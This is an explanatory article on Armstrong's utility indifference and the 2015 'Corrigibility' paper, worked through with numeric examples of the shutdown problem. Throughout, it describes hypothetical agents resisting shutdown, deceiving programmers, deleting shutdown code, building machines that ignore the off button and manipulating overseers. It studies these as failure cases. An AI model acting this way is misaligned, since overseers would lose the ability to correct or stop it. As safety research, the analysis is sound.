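# Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference and the 2015 paper "Corrigibility"

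## The shutdown problem and why a fixed reward for shutting down fails

Utility indifference is a method for editing an artificial agent's goal so that the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing its own shutdown. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University proposed it in 2010. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Armstrong co-wrote, turns the worry behind his proposal into a small formal puzzle called the shutdown problem. The task is to design a capable agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and has no incentive to prevent or cause the press. The paper tries a version of Armstrong's method on the puzzle and finds it inadequate.

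Armstrong's five-page technical report *Utility Indifference* (2010) begins with a guard who keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. Armstrong pointed out that the guard would be only a slight extra difficulty for a very intelligent AI, which would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard before defecting. According to the article *Utility indifference* on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, his was the first technical proposal for solving any part of the problem.

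Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote *Corrigibility* with Armstrong. MIRI released the text as a report in October 2014 and announced in a blog post, *New paper*, that a workshop on AI and ethics had accepted it. The workshop took place in Austin, Texas, in January 2015, at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Armstrong adapted his 2010 idea for the same workshop in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), which *Corrigibility* cites as forthcoming.

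### Why a goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

Both texts treat the AI as an expected utility maximiser. Its utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome. For each available action, the AI multiplies each outcome's number by the probability that the action leads to it, then adds up the products to get the action's expected utility. It takes the action with the highest expected utility. For example, an action with an even chance of leading to an outcome worth 10 or one worth 0 has an expected utility of 5.

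The argument for expecting advanced AI to work like this goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *AGI-08 Talk*, given in March 2008, Omohundro (2009) described a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller drives in circles, spending money without ending up anywhere better. Omohundro argued that a system able to rewrite itself would look for flaws of this kind and remove them, and that in the limit it would behave as an expected utility maximiser.

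A chess robot of that kind plays no more chess once someone turns it off, so by its own measure any action that lets this happen has very low utility. It will therefore act to stop you, even without an instinct for survival. It will also protect its goal, because it would play less chess if it stopped caring about chess. Omohundro allowed three exceptions to this, which he thought were odd cases: a utility function that refers to its own stored value, one so large that deleting unused parts saves resources, and one to which the agent adds a preference for retaliation to deter enemies.

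Soares and colleagues concluded that an AI may resist being fixed after it is built. Suppose the programmers mistakenly gave the agent a different goal from the one they intended. Even if the agent knows exactly what they meant, it still rates every outcome by the goal it has, and by that goal a correction looks like a loss. So it has a reason to prevent the correction, and often a reason to let the programmers believe that nothing needs correcting.

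Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes how far this argument reaches. He objects that an agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, and that showing survival helps with one goal does not show that it helps with the whole set. He adds that an existential catastrophe would set back many goals, so an agent that holds them has a reason to accept shutdown before it causes one. These are fair objections to the claim that advanced AI will probably resist shutdown when it matters most. They are weaker against the 2015 paper, which assumes the programmers have already got the goal wrong and asks what could still make the agent accept correction.

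### Corrigibility and the easy fixes

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it meets four conditions. It must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as the shutdown button breaks, it should tend to repair it, or at least tell the programmers. It must also preserve their ability to correct or shut down the system even as it rewrites itself or creates new systems, so any agent it builds must be corrigible too. They thought failing to achieve corrigibility would be reason to abandon a project.

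If an agent can edit its own code, its utility function has to favour shutting down. Arbital's article explains why it isn't enough to add a shutdown routine to the code and leave the goal alone. If the code still searches for ways to make paperclips, and correctly models how the routine would affect the number of future paperclips, then deleting the routine is one way to make more. The agent might also try to hide the deletion.

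Another approach is to add penalties to the utility function for deception, for blocking the shutdown button, and for building agents without buttons. Soares and colleagues reject this because the agent keeps the underlying incentive. If it gains from its programmers believing something false, it will look for a way to make them believe it that falls outside the written definition of "deception". Soares and colleagues object to this search even if it is bound to fail, because the programmers have then built a machine that looks for ways to harm them and are relying on it not to find any. They compare this to a toaster that burns bread, which nobody would fix by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

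Soares and colleagues also argue that making an agent uncertain about its utility function is not enough to make it accept correction. Such an agent might welcome correction as information, but it still follows some rule for working out the right goal from what it observes, and the programmers may have got that rule wrong. In their deliberately crude example, the rule is to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans. The agent is unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, so it will try to find out, and it will resist any attempt to stop it drugging people.

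The best-known defence of goal uncertainty came a year later. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that has a plan but doesn't know how much the plan is worth to a human. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the plan and wait, so that the human can switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks the plan has a 0.6 chance of being worth 10 and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. Waiting has an expected value of 6, because a rational human stops the plan only when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, the robot never gains by disabling the switch, and that disabling it is strictly worse than waiting if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

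The result depends heavily on how rational the human is. If she presses the switch at random half the time, waiting is worth only 1 and the robot does better to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. A robot certain of the plan's value will defer only to a perfectly rational human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) contains a related proof that, when the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

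None of this fully answers the objection in "Corrigibility". The robot in the game is assumed to aim at the human's own utility, and it correctly treats the human's use of the switch as evidence about that utility. The agent that drugs people has a bad rule for telling what counts as evidence, so it learns nothing from a button press that would change its plans. Goal uncertainty can make an agent defer if its makers get that rule right, but Soares and colleagues wanted a safeguard for when the makers get it wrong.

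### The three-step model

"Corrigibility" reduces the shutdown problem to three steps. The agent first takes an action, which can change the probability that the programmers press the shutdown button. It then makes an observation, which includes whether they have pressed the button. Finally, it takes a second action, which can be to shut down.

The programmers have two utility functions to work with. The normal utility, U_N, is their first attempt at writing down what they want. It may contain mistakes, and nobody should trust it. The shutdown utility, U_S, rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues simply assume that someone can write U_S, and they admit that this is unrealistic, since safe shutdown is hard to define. The task is to combine U_N and U_S into a single utility function that meets five conditions, which they call desiderata:

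1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects it pursues U_N.

Nayebi (2026) still uses a paraphrase of the list as the definition of corrigibility. The shutdown button is a toy example. Soares and colleagues stress that they do not expect to install one in a real machine by these methods. They chose shutdown because it is the bluntest form of correction and is simple enough to analyse completely.

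The simplest way to combine the two functions is to use U_N if the button stays unpressed and U_S if someone presses it. In the most basic version, U_S gives a fixed reward for shutting down and a smaller one for anything else. The agent will then shut down after a press whatever the two amounts are, so the first condition holds. Adding a million to both amounts wouldn't change the preferences U_S expresses on its own, but it matters a great deal once U_S is combined with U_N, because the agent then compares outcomes in which the button is pressed with outcomes in which it isn't.

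### Too small a reward and too large a reward

Theorem 1 of the paper shows that if an action is slightly worse than the agent's default according to U_N but makes a press less likely, the agent will prefer that action whenever the shutdown reward is below some threshold. Such actions include deceiving the programmers and blocking access to the button. Theorem 2 shows that a reward above some threshold will make the agent prefer an action that makes a press more likely, even though the action is worse according to U_N.

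Suppose the default action is worth 10 under U_N if the button stays unpressed, and the chance of a press is 0.5. Two other actions are each worth 9 if the button stays unpressed: resisting, which lowers the chance of a press to 0.1, and provoking, which raises it to 0.9. With a reward of 0 for shutting down, the default has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and resisting has 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1.

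| First action | Worth if unpressed | Chance of a press | Expected utility, reward 0 | Reward 10 | Reward 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Resisting | 9 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Provoking | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

The agent resists shutdown if it gains nothing from it, provokes the button press if the reward is 20, and does neither if the reward is 10. The formula in the proof of Theorem 1 gives the exact threshold for resisting. The resisting action has a value of 9, which is 1 less than the default, and it raises the chance of no press by 0.4 from the default of 0.5. The threshold is therefore 9 − (1 × 0.5 / 0.4) = 7.75, and the agent resists for any reward below that. The same arithmetic for the provoking action gives an upper threshold of 10.25.

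An agent that is rewarded for shutting down but cannot reach its own button has to get the programmers to press it, and they press it when they see something alarming. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might deliberately do harm to persuade them. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, nonetheless proposes making shutdown an AI's primary goal, as a failsafe against unexpected capability. Much of his design is meant to give a dangerously capable AI a quick and harmless way to reach the switch.

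The theorems cover only one kind of action, as the authors acknowledge. An agent that puts extra effort into making a subagent corrigible, and so reassures its programmers, also makes a sacrifice and lowers the chance that the button is pressed, but nobody would call that manipulation. Other kinds of manipulation require no sacrifice. Thorstad sets out a broader theorem, which Elliott Thornley published in 2024. Under six assumptions, including that the agent does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, the agent reliably prevents the press if it prefers its expected prospects without one, and reliably causes it if it prefers its prospects after one. Thorstad replies that a human's request to shut down is evidence that should make the agent think disaster more likely if it carries on, and that an agent that respects human wishes would mind tampering after such a request.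 That reply works only if the agent's utility function already counts the disaster as bad, and nothing in the 2015 model guarantees that U_N does.

### Why no fixed number lasts

In the example, a reward of 10 works. Soares and colleagues choose the same amount for this simple case, setting the reward equal to the most utility the agent could get with the button unpressed. Any reward between 7.75 and 10.25 is safe, but the range is this wide only because manipulation lowers the agent's utility by a full unit. If manipulation lowered it by only 0.1, the safe range would shrink to between 9.775 and 10.025. The reward must therefore be more exact as the agent learns to manipulate people with less loss of utility.

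The programmers would have to know this number when they build the agent, and they may have no idea how much utility it will find in the world. Even if they guess correctly, the right number can change later. Soares and colleagues imagine that the agent wins the lottery. If the reward stays at 10 while the default action becomes worth 100 and the resisting action 99, with the same chances of a press as before, the default has an expected utility of 55 and resisting has 90.1, so the agent tries to prevent the press. If things go badly instead, and the default is worth 2 and the provoking action 1, the default has an expected utility of 6 and provoking has 9.1, so the agent tries to get itself shut down.

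A fixed bonus can fail even without good or bad luck, if the AI learns a new fact. Armstrong gave an example in the comments on his post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* on the forum LessWrong. An AI does not know whether it has a backup copy. It values survival at 2 either way, but it values destruction at 2 if there is a backup and at 0 if there isn't. While it thinks both cases equally likely, destruction averages 1, so a bonus of 1 for being destroyed makes it indifferent. If it then learns that there is no backup, destruction is worth only 1 even with the bonus, and the AI again has a reason to save itself. To keep the AI indifferent, the bonus has to depend on everything the AI has learned up to the moment of the switch, which is how Armstrong's method defines it.

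## Armstrong's case: make the agent indifferent to the switch

Armstrong's 2010 report replaces a fixed reward with an amount calculated from the AI's own utility function. The guard with the detonator would be more useful if the AI rated its own destruction exactly as highly as a successful defection. The AI would then have no reason to seize the explosives before defecting, because a plan without that step is simpler and less likely to fail. Setting the two utilities equal by hand would require the programmers to know what utility the AI gives to defection, and if they knew that, they would just set it to zero or minus infinity.

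### The 2010 construction

Armstrong's way round this is to pick a random event, X, such as one result of a quantum measurement, and to connect it to the explosives so that X very probably sets them off. The possible worlds in which the measurement takes place then fall into groups. Two worlds belong to the same group if they have the same history up to the measurement, so that nobody could tell them apart until then. Call one such group E. X happens in some of its worlds, E1, and not in the others, E0. U(E1) and U(E0) are the average utilities of these two parts, weighted by probability. The new utility function is the same as the old one, u, except in the worlds where X happens. There it is

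u − U(E1) + U(E0).

Suppose the explosion leads to one of two equally likely worlds, which the AI values at 0 and 4. Suppose also that the worlds without an explosion are worth 8 on average. The explosion worlds average 2, so the correction term is −2 + 8 = 6, and adding it makes them worth 6 and 10. Their average is now 8, the same as without an explosion. The gap between them is still 4, so the AI ranks them against each other as before.

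Averaging the new utility over E1 gives U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0), which is U(E0), so the two sides of every group have the same average utility. They stay equal whatever the AI learns before the measurement, because the worlds in a group share a history and any evidence rules out either all of them or none. In the example, the AI expects 8 whether the chance of an explosion is 1% or 99%, so it has no reason to change that chance.

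The correction for the AI that may have a backup copy starts at 1, rises to 2 if the AI learns it has no backup, and falls to 0 if it learns it has one. Armstrong proved that an AI can group such cases together and split them later without invalidating its earlier calculations.

The main attraction of the method is that the programmers need access to u but don't have to understand it or say what would count as defection. Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement for X because its probability stays constant however much the AI learns. If the AI could work out in advance that X was certain, it would have to average over worlds it knew to be impossible, which means dividing zero by zero.

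Sorting the worlds into groups is harder. Humans are unlikely to manage it, and Armstrong thought leaving it to the AI was potentially dangerous. As a partial check, he suggested that people with a cruder, readable version of the utility function could confirm that the two averages match for any groups they can tell apart.

He also worried about AIs that rewrite themselves. He expected such an AI to replace one indifferent utility function with another, since it would normally gain nothing by dropping the indifference, but he could not prove it. Another agent might, for example, threaten to blow up any AI with an indifferent utility function, which would give the AI a reason to drop it. The AI might also raise the utility of defecting in worlds where the measurement never takes place, because the correction doesn't apply to those worlds.

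### A button on a wire

In the 2015 workshop paper, Armstrong put the random event inside the shutdown mechanism. Pressing the button sends a signal along a wire, where a random process nearly always lets it through but sometimes blocks it. The programmers only have to define this blocking event for the AI, which is easier than defining a button press. They then correct the utility of worlds where the signal gets through to match the utility of worlds where it doesn't.

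The AI will then act as if the signal were always going to be blocked, even though it knows this almost never happens. People had suggested making the AI believe that nobody would ever press the button, to get the same behaviour. Armstrong objected that this belief is hard to specify, and that nobody can predict how false beliefs will affect a potential superintelligence. His method changes the AI's values and leaves its beliefs accurate. If the programmers instead adjusted the value of the blocked worlds to match that of the shutdown worlds, the AI would act as if shutdown always worked.

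Because the block is random, the agent cannot choose the situations in which it happens. Soares and colleagues tested a version that instead uses an unpressed button as the comparison case. In that version, the agent can make the unpressed case look better by arranging a press when things go badly.

The method can also be applied to an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. An oracle might word its answers to manipulate the people who read them. Armstrong suggested passing each answer through a process with a tiny chance of erasing it, and matching the utility of the worlds in which people read the answer to that of the worlds in which they never see it. The oracle then gains nothing from any effect its answers have on readers.

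An indifferent AI won't fight for control of the button, but it won't protect it either. Armstrong accepted that the AI may dismantle the button if it needs the parts, and he concluded that the programmers must add more active safeguards. *Learning values versus indifference* makes the same point about an AI that learns its values from people. Indifference removes the AI's incentive to manipulate the learning process but gives it no incentive to preserve that process.

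### From shutdown to any change of goal

Most of the 2015 paper is about this second kind of AI, which has to act on its current values while it learns better ones. Armstrong's example is an agent that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It thinks cakes and deaths are equally likely to be what matters, and it can ask which. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it has worked out that the answer would be "cake", then asking leads to one cake, which it values at 1, so it prefers not to ask.

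Armstrong stated a condition that rules this out. Roughly, whatever other facts the agent takes as given, no action may change, on average, the values it expects to end up with. He didn't know how to build a learner that meets this condition, so he used indifference as a "rough and ready" substitute.

The agent starts out maximising u, and a signal tells it to maximise v instead. As before, there is a tiny chance that a random event blocks the signal, this time for good. Write u→v for the case in which the signal gets through and u→u for the case in which it doesn't. At the switch, the agent's utility becomes

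v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u),

plus any constants left over from earlier switches. E stands for the agent's expectation at that moment. The first correction takes away what the agent expects to get from its new goal, and the second gives it what it would have expected from the old one.

Suppose u counts paperclips and v counts staples. At the switch, the agent expects 10 paperclips if it keeps its old goal and 3 staples if it changes. Its utility becomes v − 3 + 10, and since it expects v to be 3, it expects a total of 10, the same as if it had kept its old goal. If it had built a staple factory beforehand, without giving up any paperclips, and now expected 50 staples, its utility would be v − 50 + 10, which it would also expect to equal 10. It therefore gains nothing from preparing for the switch, delaying it or speeding it up. After the switch, the two added constants stay fixed and each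 further staple adds 1 to its utility, so the agent makes staples.

*Indifference utility functions* shows that a fixed utility function can implement the rule. The function equals v plus the correction if someone presses the button and the signal gets through, and u otherwise.

Before the switch, the agent plans as if it will never come. Suppose it can make 5 paperclips today or 8 next week, and it knows that it will change to staples tomorrow. Armstrong proved that it will wait for the 8, and so it never makes any paperclips. An hour before it starts to want staples, it would also melt down a warehouse full of them to make one more paperclip. He called this sort of sacrifice a required feature of indifference, though perhaps an undesirable one. This seems hard to avoid, since an agent that cared about staples in advance would have a reason to influence the switch. In the comments on *Double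 indifference is better indifference*, he added that the agent will accept bets at any odds against ever becoming a v-maximiser.

The rule covers only the changes the programmers have provided for, and the agent will still resist any others. It also doesn't help the programmers choose v. Armstrong thought that getting the agent to arrive at values friendly to humans was the much bigger part of the problem.

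### An agent that distorts its own expectations

The correction depends on what the agent expects at the moment of the switch. *Double Corrigibility* points out that an agent able to rewrite its estimator, the part of it that forms these expectations, would want to make the estimator optimistic about u and pessimistic about v to get a larger correction.

*Example of double indifference* illustrates this with a coin toss. Let u be worth 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and let v be the reverse. The agent knows that it will switch from u to v before the toss. If it keeps an honest estimator, it expects 0.5 from either goal, so the correction is zero and its total is 0.5. If it first makes itself certain of heads, then at the switch it expects 1 from u and 0 from v, so the correction is 1. That plan is worth 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 according to the honest estimator it has now. Distorted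 beliefs would lead to worse decisions later, but when Armstrong added a bet that the deluded agent would get wrong, the larger correction still outweighed the loss.

Armstrong's remedy, double indifference, adds a second correction when the agent changes its estimator. This cancels the later corrections the agent expects and replaces them with the ones its present estimator would calculate. In the coin example it takes away 1 and adds 0, so both plans are worth 0.5. The agent can still adopt a more accurate estimator to make better decisions. Armstrong also proved that the original correction is enough if the agent always expects its later estimates to equal its present ones on average. An ideal Bayesian reasoner meets that condition, but a real machine that can edit its own code may not.

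### Learners that people interrupt

An agent can learn from experience to avoid shutdown, without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. In its example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it gets 0. Carrying therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting does, and the robot learns to stay inside.

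Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's behaviour rather than part of its task. They call an agent safely interruptible if, however people interrupt it, it still learns the behaviour that would be best if it were never interrupted again. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, does this under the usual technical conditions. It estimates an action's value by assuming that the best available action will follow, so forced shutdowns don't lower its estimates. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action that actually follows, so it learns to avoid interruptions. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it instead uses the action it would have chosen without the interruption.

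The proofs need interruptions to be somewhat random, so that the agent keeps exploring, although the probability of interruption can rise towards 1. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every learning algorithm can be made safe in this way. They also noted that an interruption at a known time, such as 2 a.m. every night, may need a different solution, because the agent should prepare for it.

Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, used one formula for both interruptions and changes of goal. The agent receives a compensatory reward equal to the value it expects from its old reward function and old behaviour, minus the value it expects from the new ones. For Q-learning this reward is zero, because an interruption doesn't change the reward function and the agent's value estimates don't depend on the behaviour it is following.

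### The concert robot

In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) sorted the techniques by purpose. The first purpose is to make an agent's reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to manipulate that event. The second is "effective disbelief", where the agent acts as if an event could never happen. The third is a seamless transition from one reward to another.

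They use one example throughout, a robot at a concert. At the door it decides who gets a wristband marking them as old enough to drink. Half the people who arrive are adults, and the robot's impression of their age is right two times in three. It loses 1 point each time it asks for identification. A human checks 1% of the people the robot hasn't checked, corrects any mistake and deducts 1 point from the robot for it. Later the robot works at the bar, where it earns 1 point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to someone without one.

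If the robot gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, its expected utility is 149/300 per person, or about 0.5. Giving one to everybody has an expected utility of 99/100, so the robot does that.

The correction term is applied between the two jobs. It removes the robot's expected earnings at the bar, so only the fines at the door can affect its choice. On average, the robot loses 1/200 per person in fines if it gives everybody a wristband, and 1/300 if it goes by appearance. It therefore goes by appearance, and later still serves everyone who has a wristband. Effective disbelief gives the same result by counting the robot's rewards only when a human checks the person's age, which makes the robot behave as if a human will check everybody.

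Armstrong and O'Rourke admit that an agent could delete the correction term without gaining or losing any expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward, so that the agent would lose something by deleting the term. But this weakens the indifference. If the agent keeps 1% of what it expects from the new goal, the 3 staples in the earlier example give it an extra 0.03, which hardly matters. An agent that could arrange for 5,000 staples, though, would gain 50, five times what it expects from paperclips, and would have good reason to cause the switch.

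### Several agents at once

An agent that is indifferent to its own interruption may still have an incentive to interrupt another agent. In *Indifference*, Armstrong (2019) imagines two self-driving cars that practise on an icy track for a race in the tropics. When a car skids, its controllers brake it remotely and correct its reward so that it won't learn to avoid ice, a habit that would be useless in the real race. The second car has a 0.4 chance of winning, but discovers that pushing the first car onto the ice guarantees a win. The first car is indifferent to being pushed because the correction makes up for its loss.

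The solution is to correct both rewards whenever either car is interrupted. The first car's reward falls from 0.6 to 0, so the correction adds 0.6, while the second car's rises from 0.4 to 1, so the correction subtracts 0.6. David Manheim objected in the comments that the designers would have to know a great deal about every agent involved, and that a new agent could upset the balance.

### Stratified indifference

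Most of these schemes make the agent behave as if the switch will fail, so it plans for an unusual situation. Armstrong (2017), in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, observed that people who press a button and see nothing happen will try again, look for another way to shut the AI down, or panic. *The best value indifference method (so far)* adds that the AI may manipulate people to prevent these reactions.

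It would be more natural to make the AI indifferent between people choosing u and people choosing v, but an AI can exploit that comparison. Suppose people are equally likely to choose either goal, and the AI has a lottery ticket with a 0.1 chance of winning. If the ticket wins, the AI can raise the value of the chosen goal to 1. If it loses, u stays at 0 and v at 0.5. The AI then arranges for people to choose u if the ticket wins and v if it loses. This makes u worth 1 whenever people choose it. A correction that brings v up to the same level gives the AI 1 every time, even though it still loses the lottery nine times out of ten.

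Armstrong tried to prevent this with stratified indifference. The AI judges each outcome by the goal that people would have chosen if it had done nothing. If it does nothing, its expected utility is 0.1 where they would have chosen u and 0.55 where they would have chosen v, an average of 0.325. If it ties their choice to the ticket, the second figure drops to 0.5, because after a win it pursues u even where they would have chosen v. The average is then 0.3, so the AI leaves the choice alone.

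Armstrong soon found a problem with the original formula, from *Corrigibility through stratified indifference*. In his example, one event determines which goal people choose, and another determines which goal is worth 1 and which is worth 0. If the AI does nothing, the two events are linked so that people always choose the goal worth 0. The AI can reverse the link, and if people's choice comes first, the formula gives reversing it a value of 1 and doing nothing a value of 0. Armstrong thought reversing the link was sensible, much like waiting to see what people want and then doing it, but it didn't fit the idea of indifference.

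The later version has a more serious fault. Jessica Taylor suggested in the comments that an AI built this way would sometimes ignore the shutdown signal, and Armstrong agreed. This matters most in a situation described in *Simplified explanation of stratification*, where people decide to change the AI's goal only because they have seen it behave badly. They would not have changed the goal if the AI had done nothing, so the AI keeps its old one.

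## The 2015 paper's case that indifference is not enough

The version of the method that Soares and colleagues tested has no blocking event and uses the unpressed button for comparison. After a first action, a1, the agent's utility is

- U_N if the button is unpressed
- U_S + f(a1) if someone has pressed it.

The correction term f(a1) is worked out separately for each first action:

f(a1) = E[U_N | unpressed; a1] − E[U_S | pressed; a1].

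Each E is the average utility the agent expects in that case after taking a1. The positive part is a bonus equal to what the agent would have expected with the button unpressed, so it has no reason to prevent a press. The negative part is a penalty that subtracts what the agent expects to get from U_S, so it has no reason to cause a press. An agent that acts more than twice would need a bonus and a penalty for every history it could have reached.

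The definition isn't circular, even though the penalty f depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on its utility, which includes f. By the time someone presses the button, the first action is in the past and f is a constant. Adding the same constant to every remaining option doesn't change which one is best, so the agent picks the final action with the highest U_S, and f can be calculated from that action.

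### What the correction achieves

The same reasoning proves Theorem 3: once someone presses the button, the agent acts exactly as a U_S maximiser would, and so shuts down.

Theorem 4 deals with the incentives before the press. In the earlier example, a fixed reward of 20 for shutting down made the agent provoke a press. With the correction, f for the default action is 10 − 20 = −10, so the default is worth 20 − 10 = 10 after a press, the same as without one. Resisting and provoking are worth 9 either way. The chance of a press no longer affects the comparison, so the agent takes the default. If it wins the lottery and the default rises to 100, f rises to 80 and the default is still worth the same with or without a press. The programmers don't have to guess any number in advance.

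In general, the penalty cancels the expected U_S and leaves the bonus, so every action is worth E[U_N | unpressed; a1] whether or not the button is pressed. The agent won't give up any U_N, however little, to change the probability of a press. It therefore chooses its first action exactly as a U_N maximiser would if it believed that nobody would press the button (Theorem 5). If the button stays unpressed, the agent continues to maximise U_N.

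This looks like most of what the five conditions ask for. Soares and colleagues found two faults, and both follow from Theorem 4.

### Machinery that doesn't stop

Suppose the agent is starting a construction project and has to write the software for the heavy machinery. It can make the machines halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but this takes a little extra time and computing power, which lowers the project's value under U_N from 100 to 99.9. Suppose also that U_S is 10 if everything halts after a press and −1,000 if the machines keep running.

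| Software | U_N if unpressed | U_S if pressed | Correction | Total if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 99.9 | 10 | 89.9 | 99.9 |
| Ignores the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the button. It expects a disaster under U_S if someone presses the button, but the correction offsets the whole loss and adds the 0.1 saved on programming. The agent would make the same choice if the −1,000 were minus a billion. Theorem 6 shows that, in general, the agent prefers an action that gains even a little U_N to one that does better under U_S, no matter how much better.

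The agent treats its own code the same way. Arbital's article credits the argument to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, and draws the lesson that nobody should put a minus sign in front of a utility function. It concludes that a self-modifying AI will not keep its shutdown function. Strictly, the agent doesn't mind keeping the function if doing so uses no resources, but it will delete it to free a little memory. The article also considers recalculating the correction as time passes without including the later corrections in the agent's present goal. In that case, the agent objects to its future self using a different correction, which gives it another reason to rewrite itself.

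The fault is hard to separate from the method's main attraction. The correction was meant to make the agent behave like a true U_N maximiser until someone pressed the button, and a true U_N maximiser would take the extra 0.1 regardless of U_S.

### Whether Armstrong's version escapes

Soares and colleagues add that Armstrong's version avoids this failure, though his agent still acts as if it had incorrect beliefs and takes bad gambles. Armstrong disagrees in his paper for the same workshop. In a footnote, he says the main problems "Corrigibility" raises for his approach are that the agent might have no motive to preserve the machinery that updates its values, or might create subagents without it. He thinks a small tweak might solve these problems, but does not give one.

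The formulas support the footnote. In the construction example, U_N is the u and U_S is the v in Armstrong's formula for a switch from u to v. Software that ignores the button lowers v to −1,000, but the formula subtracts the expected −1,000, which cancels the loss. This leaves the value of u in the blocked case, which is 100 for the software that ignores the button and 99.9 for the software that obeys it. For the key step, Armstrong proved in a lemma that an agent about to switch to v is indifferent between actions that change only the value of v. If one of those actions also raises u slightly, the agent will choose it.

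Armstrong's version can even make the problem worse if the machines have their own receivers, which pick up the button press before it reaches the random block. In the rare case where the block works, the agent keeps its old goal but the obedient machines stop anyway, so the project loses value under u. Since the agent plans for exactly that case, it has a reason to build machines that ignore the button, even if obedient ones take no extra resources to build. The designers could avoid this by connecting every machine after the block, but the agent has no reason to connect them that way itself.

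The remark about incorrect beliefs and bad gambles makes more sense as a comment on the paper's other objection, where the blocking event does make a difference.

### Managing the news

Theorem 4 shows that the agent won't sacrifice U_N to make a press more or less likely, but the agent can still choose the circumstances in which a press happens. It ranks its actions by how well things go if the button stays unpressed, so it can improve an action's score by arranging for the button to be pressed whenever things go badly.

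Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss that is worth 10 under U_N if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, heads and tails are equally likely in the unpressed case, so the expected utility there is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility in the unpressed case is 10. The correction raises the pressed case to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm even though the coin still lands tails half the time.

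The desired outcome can be arbitrarily unlikely. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of winning a gamble can arrange to be shut down whenever it loses, and it will then value the gamble as if it were sure to win.

The agent can also have an incentive to prevent a press. If someone else has built an arm that presses the button after heads, the button stays unpressed only after tails, which is worth 0, so the agent gains 5 by removing the arm. The same problem arises with programmers who would press the button after an event that U_N rates very highly. U_N may be wrong, and such an event could be what alarms them. The agent then has a reason to change the programmers so that they no longer react. If the agent can't reach its own button, it may commit itself to doing something destructive whenever U_N rates the outcome poorly, so that people shut it down. The method therefore fails both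 the condition against preventing a press and the condition against causing one.

Arbital's article shows that the fault doesn't depend on the correction term. Its example is an AI that always gives the unpressed case a weight of 0.75 and the pressed case a weight of 0.25, whatever the real chance of a press. An asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth, which would have very low utility under U_N. The AI takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. It then acts as if the chance of a hit had fallen to 25%, because hits now occur only in the pressed case.

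The coin example might be repaired by calculating the correction after the coin has landed. After tails, the bonus would be the utility the agent expects from tails with the button unpressed, which is 0. But once the arm is in place, the button is always pressed after tails, so there are no cases from which to calculate that expectation. Armstrong's blocking event supplies them. However reliably the arm presses the button, the signal occasionally fails to get through, so the agent is sometimes still running after the coin has landed tails.

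### The lottery objection of 2010

A commenter had raised a similar objection when Armstrong first posted his idea on a forum in 2010. Suppose a lottery ticket has a 1% chance of a gain worth 99 and a 99% chance of a loss worth 1. Its expected value is 0.99 − 0.99 = 0. An agent indifferent to dying could buy the ticket and commit to killing itself if it loses. It survives only if it wins, so survival is worth 99. Indifference makes death worth the same, so the agent values the plan at 99.

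Armstrong replied that his agent is indifferent only to the result of one random event in the detonator, not to dying in general. If the agent loses the lottery, all it can do is set off the detonator, which then either explodes or, very rarely, fails. The agent has lost the lottery in both cases, so the correction leaves out the worlds in which it wins and never touches the detonator.

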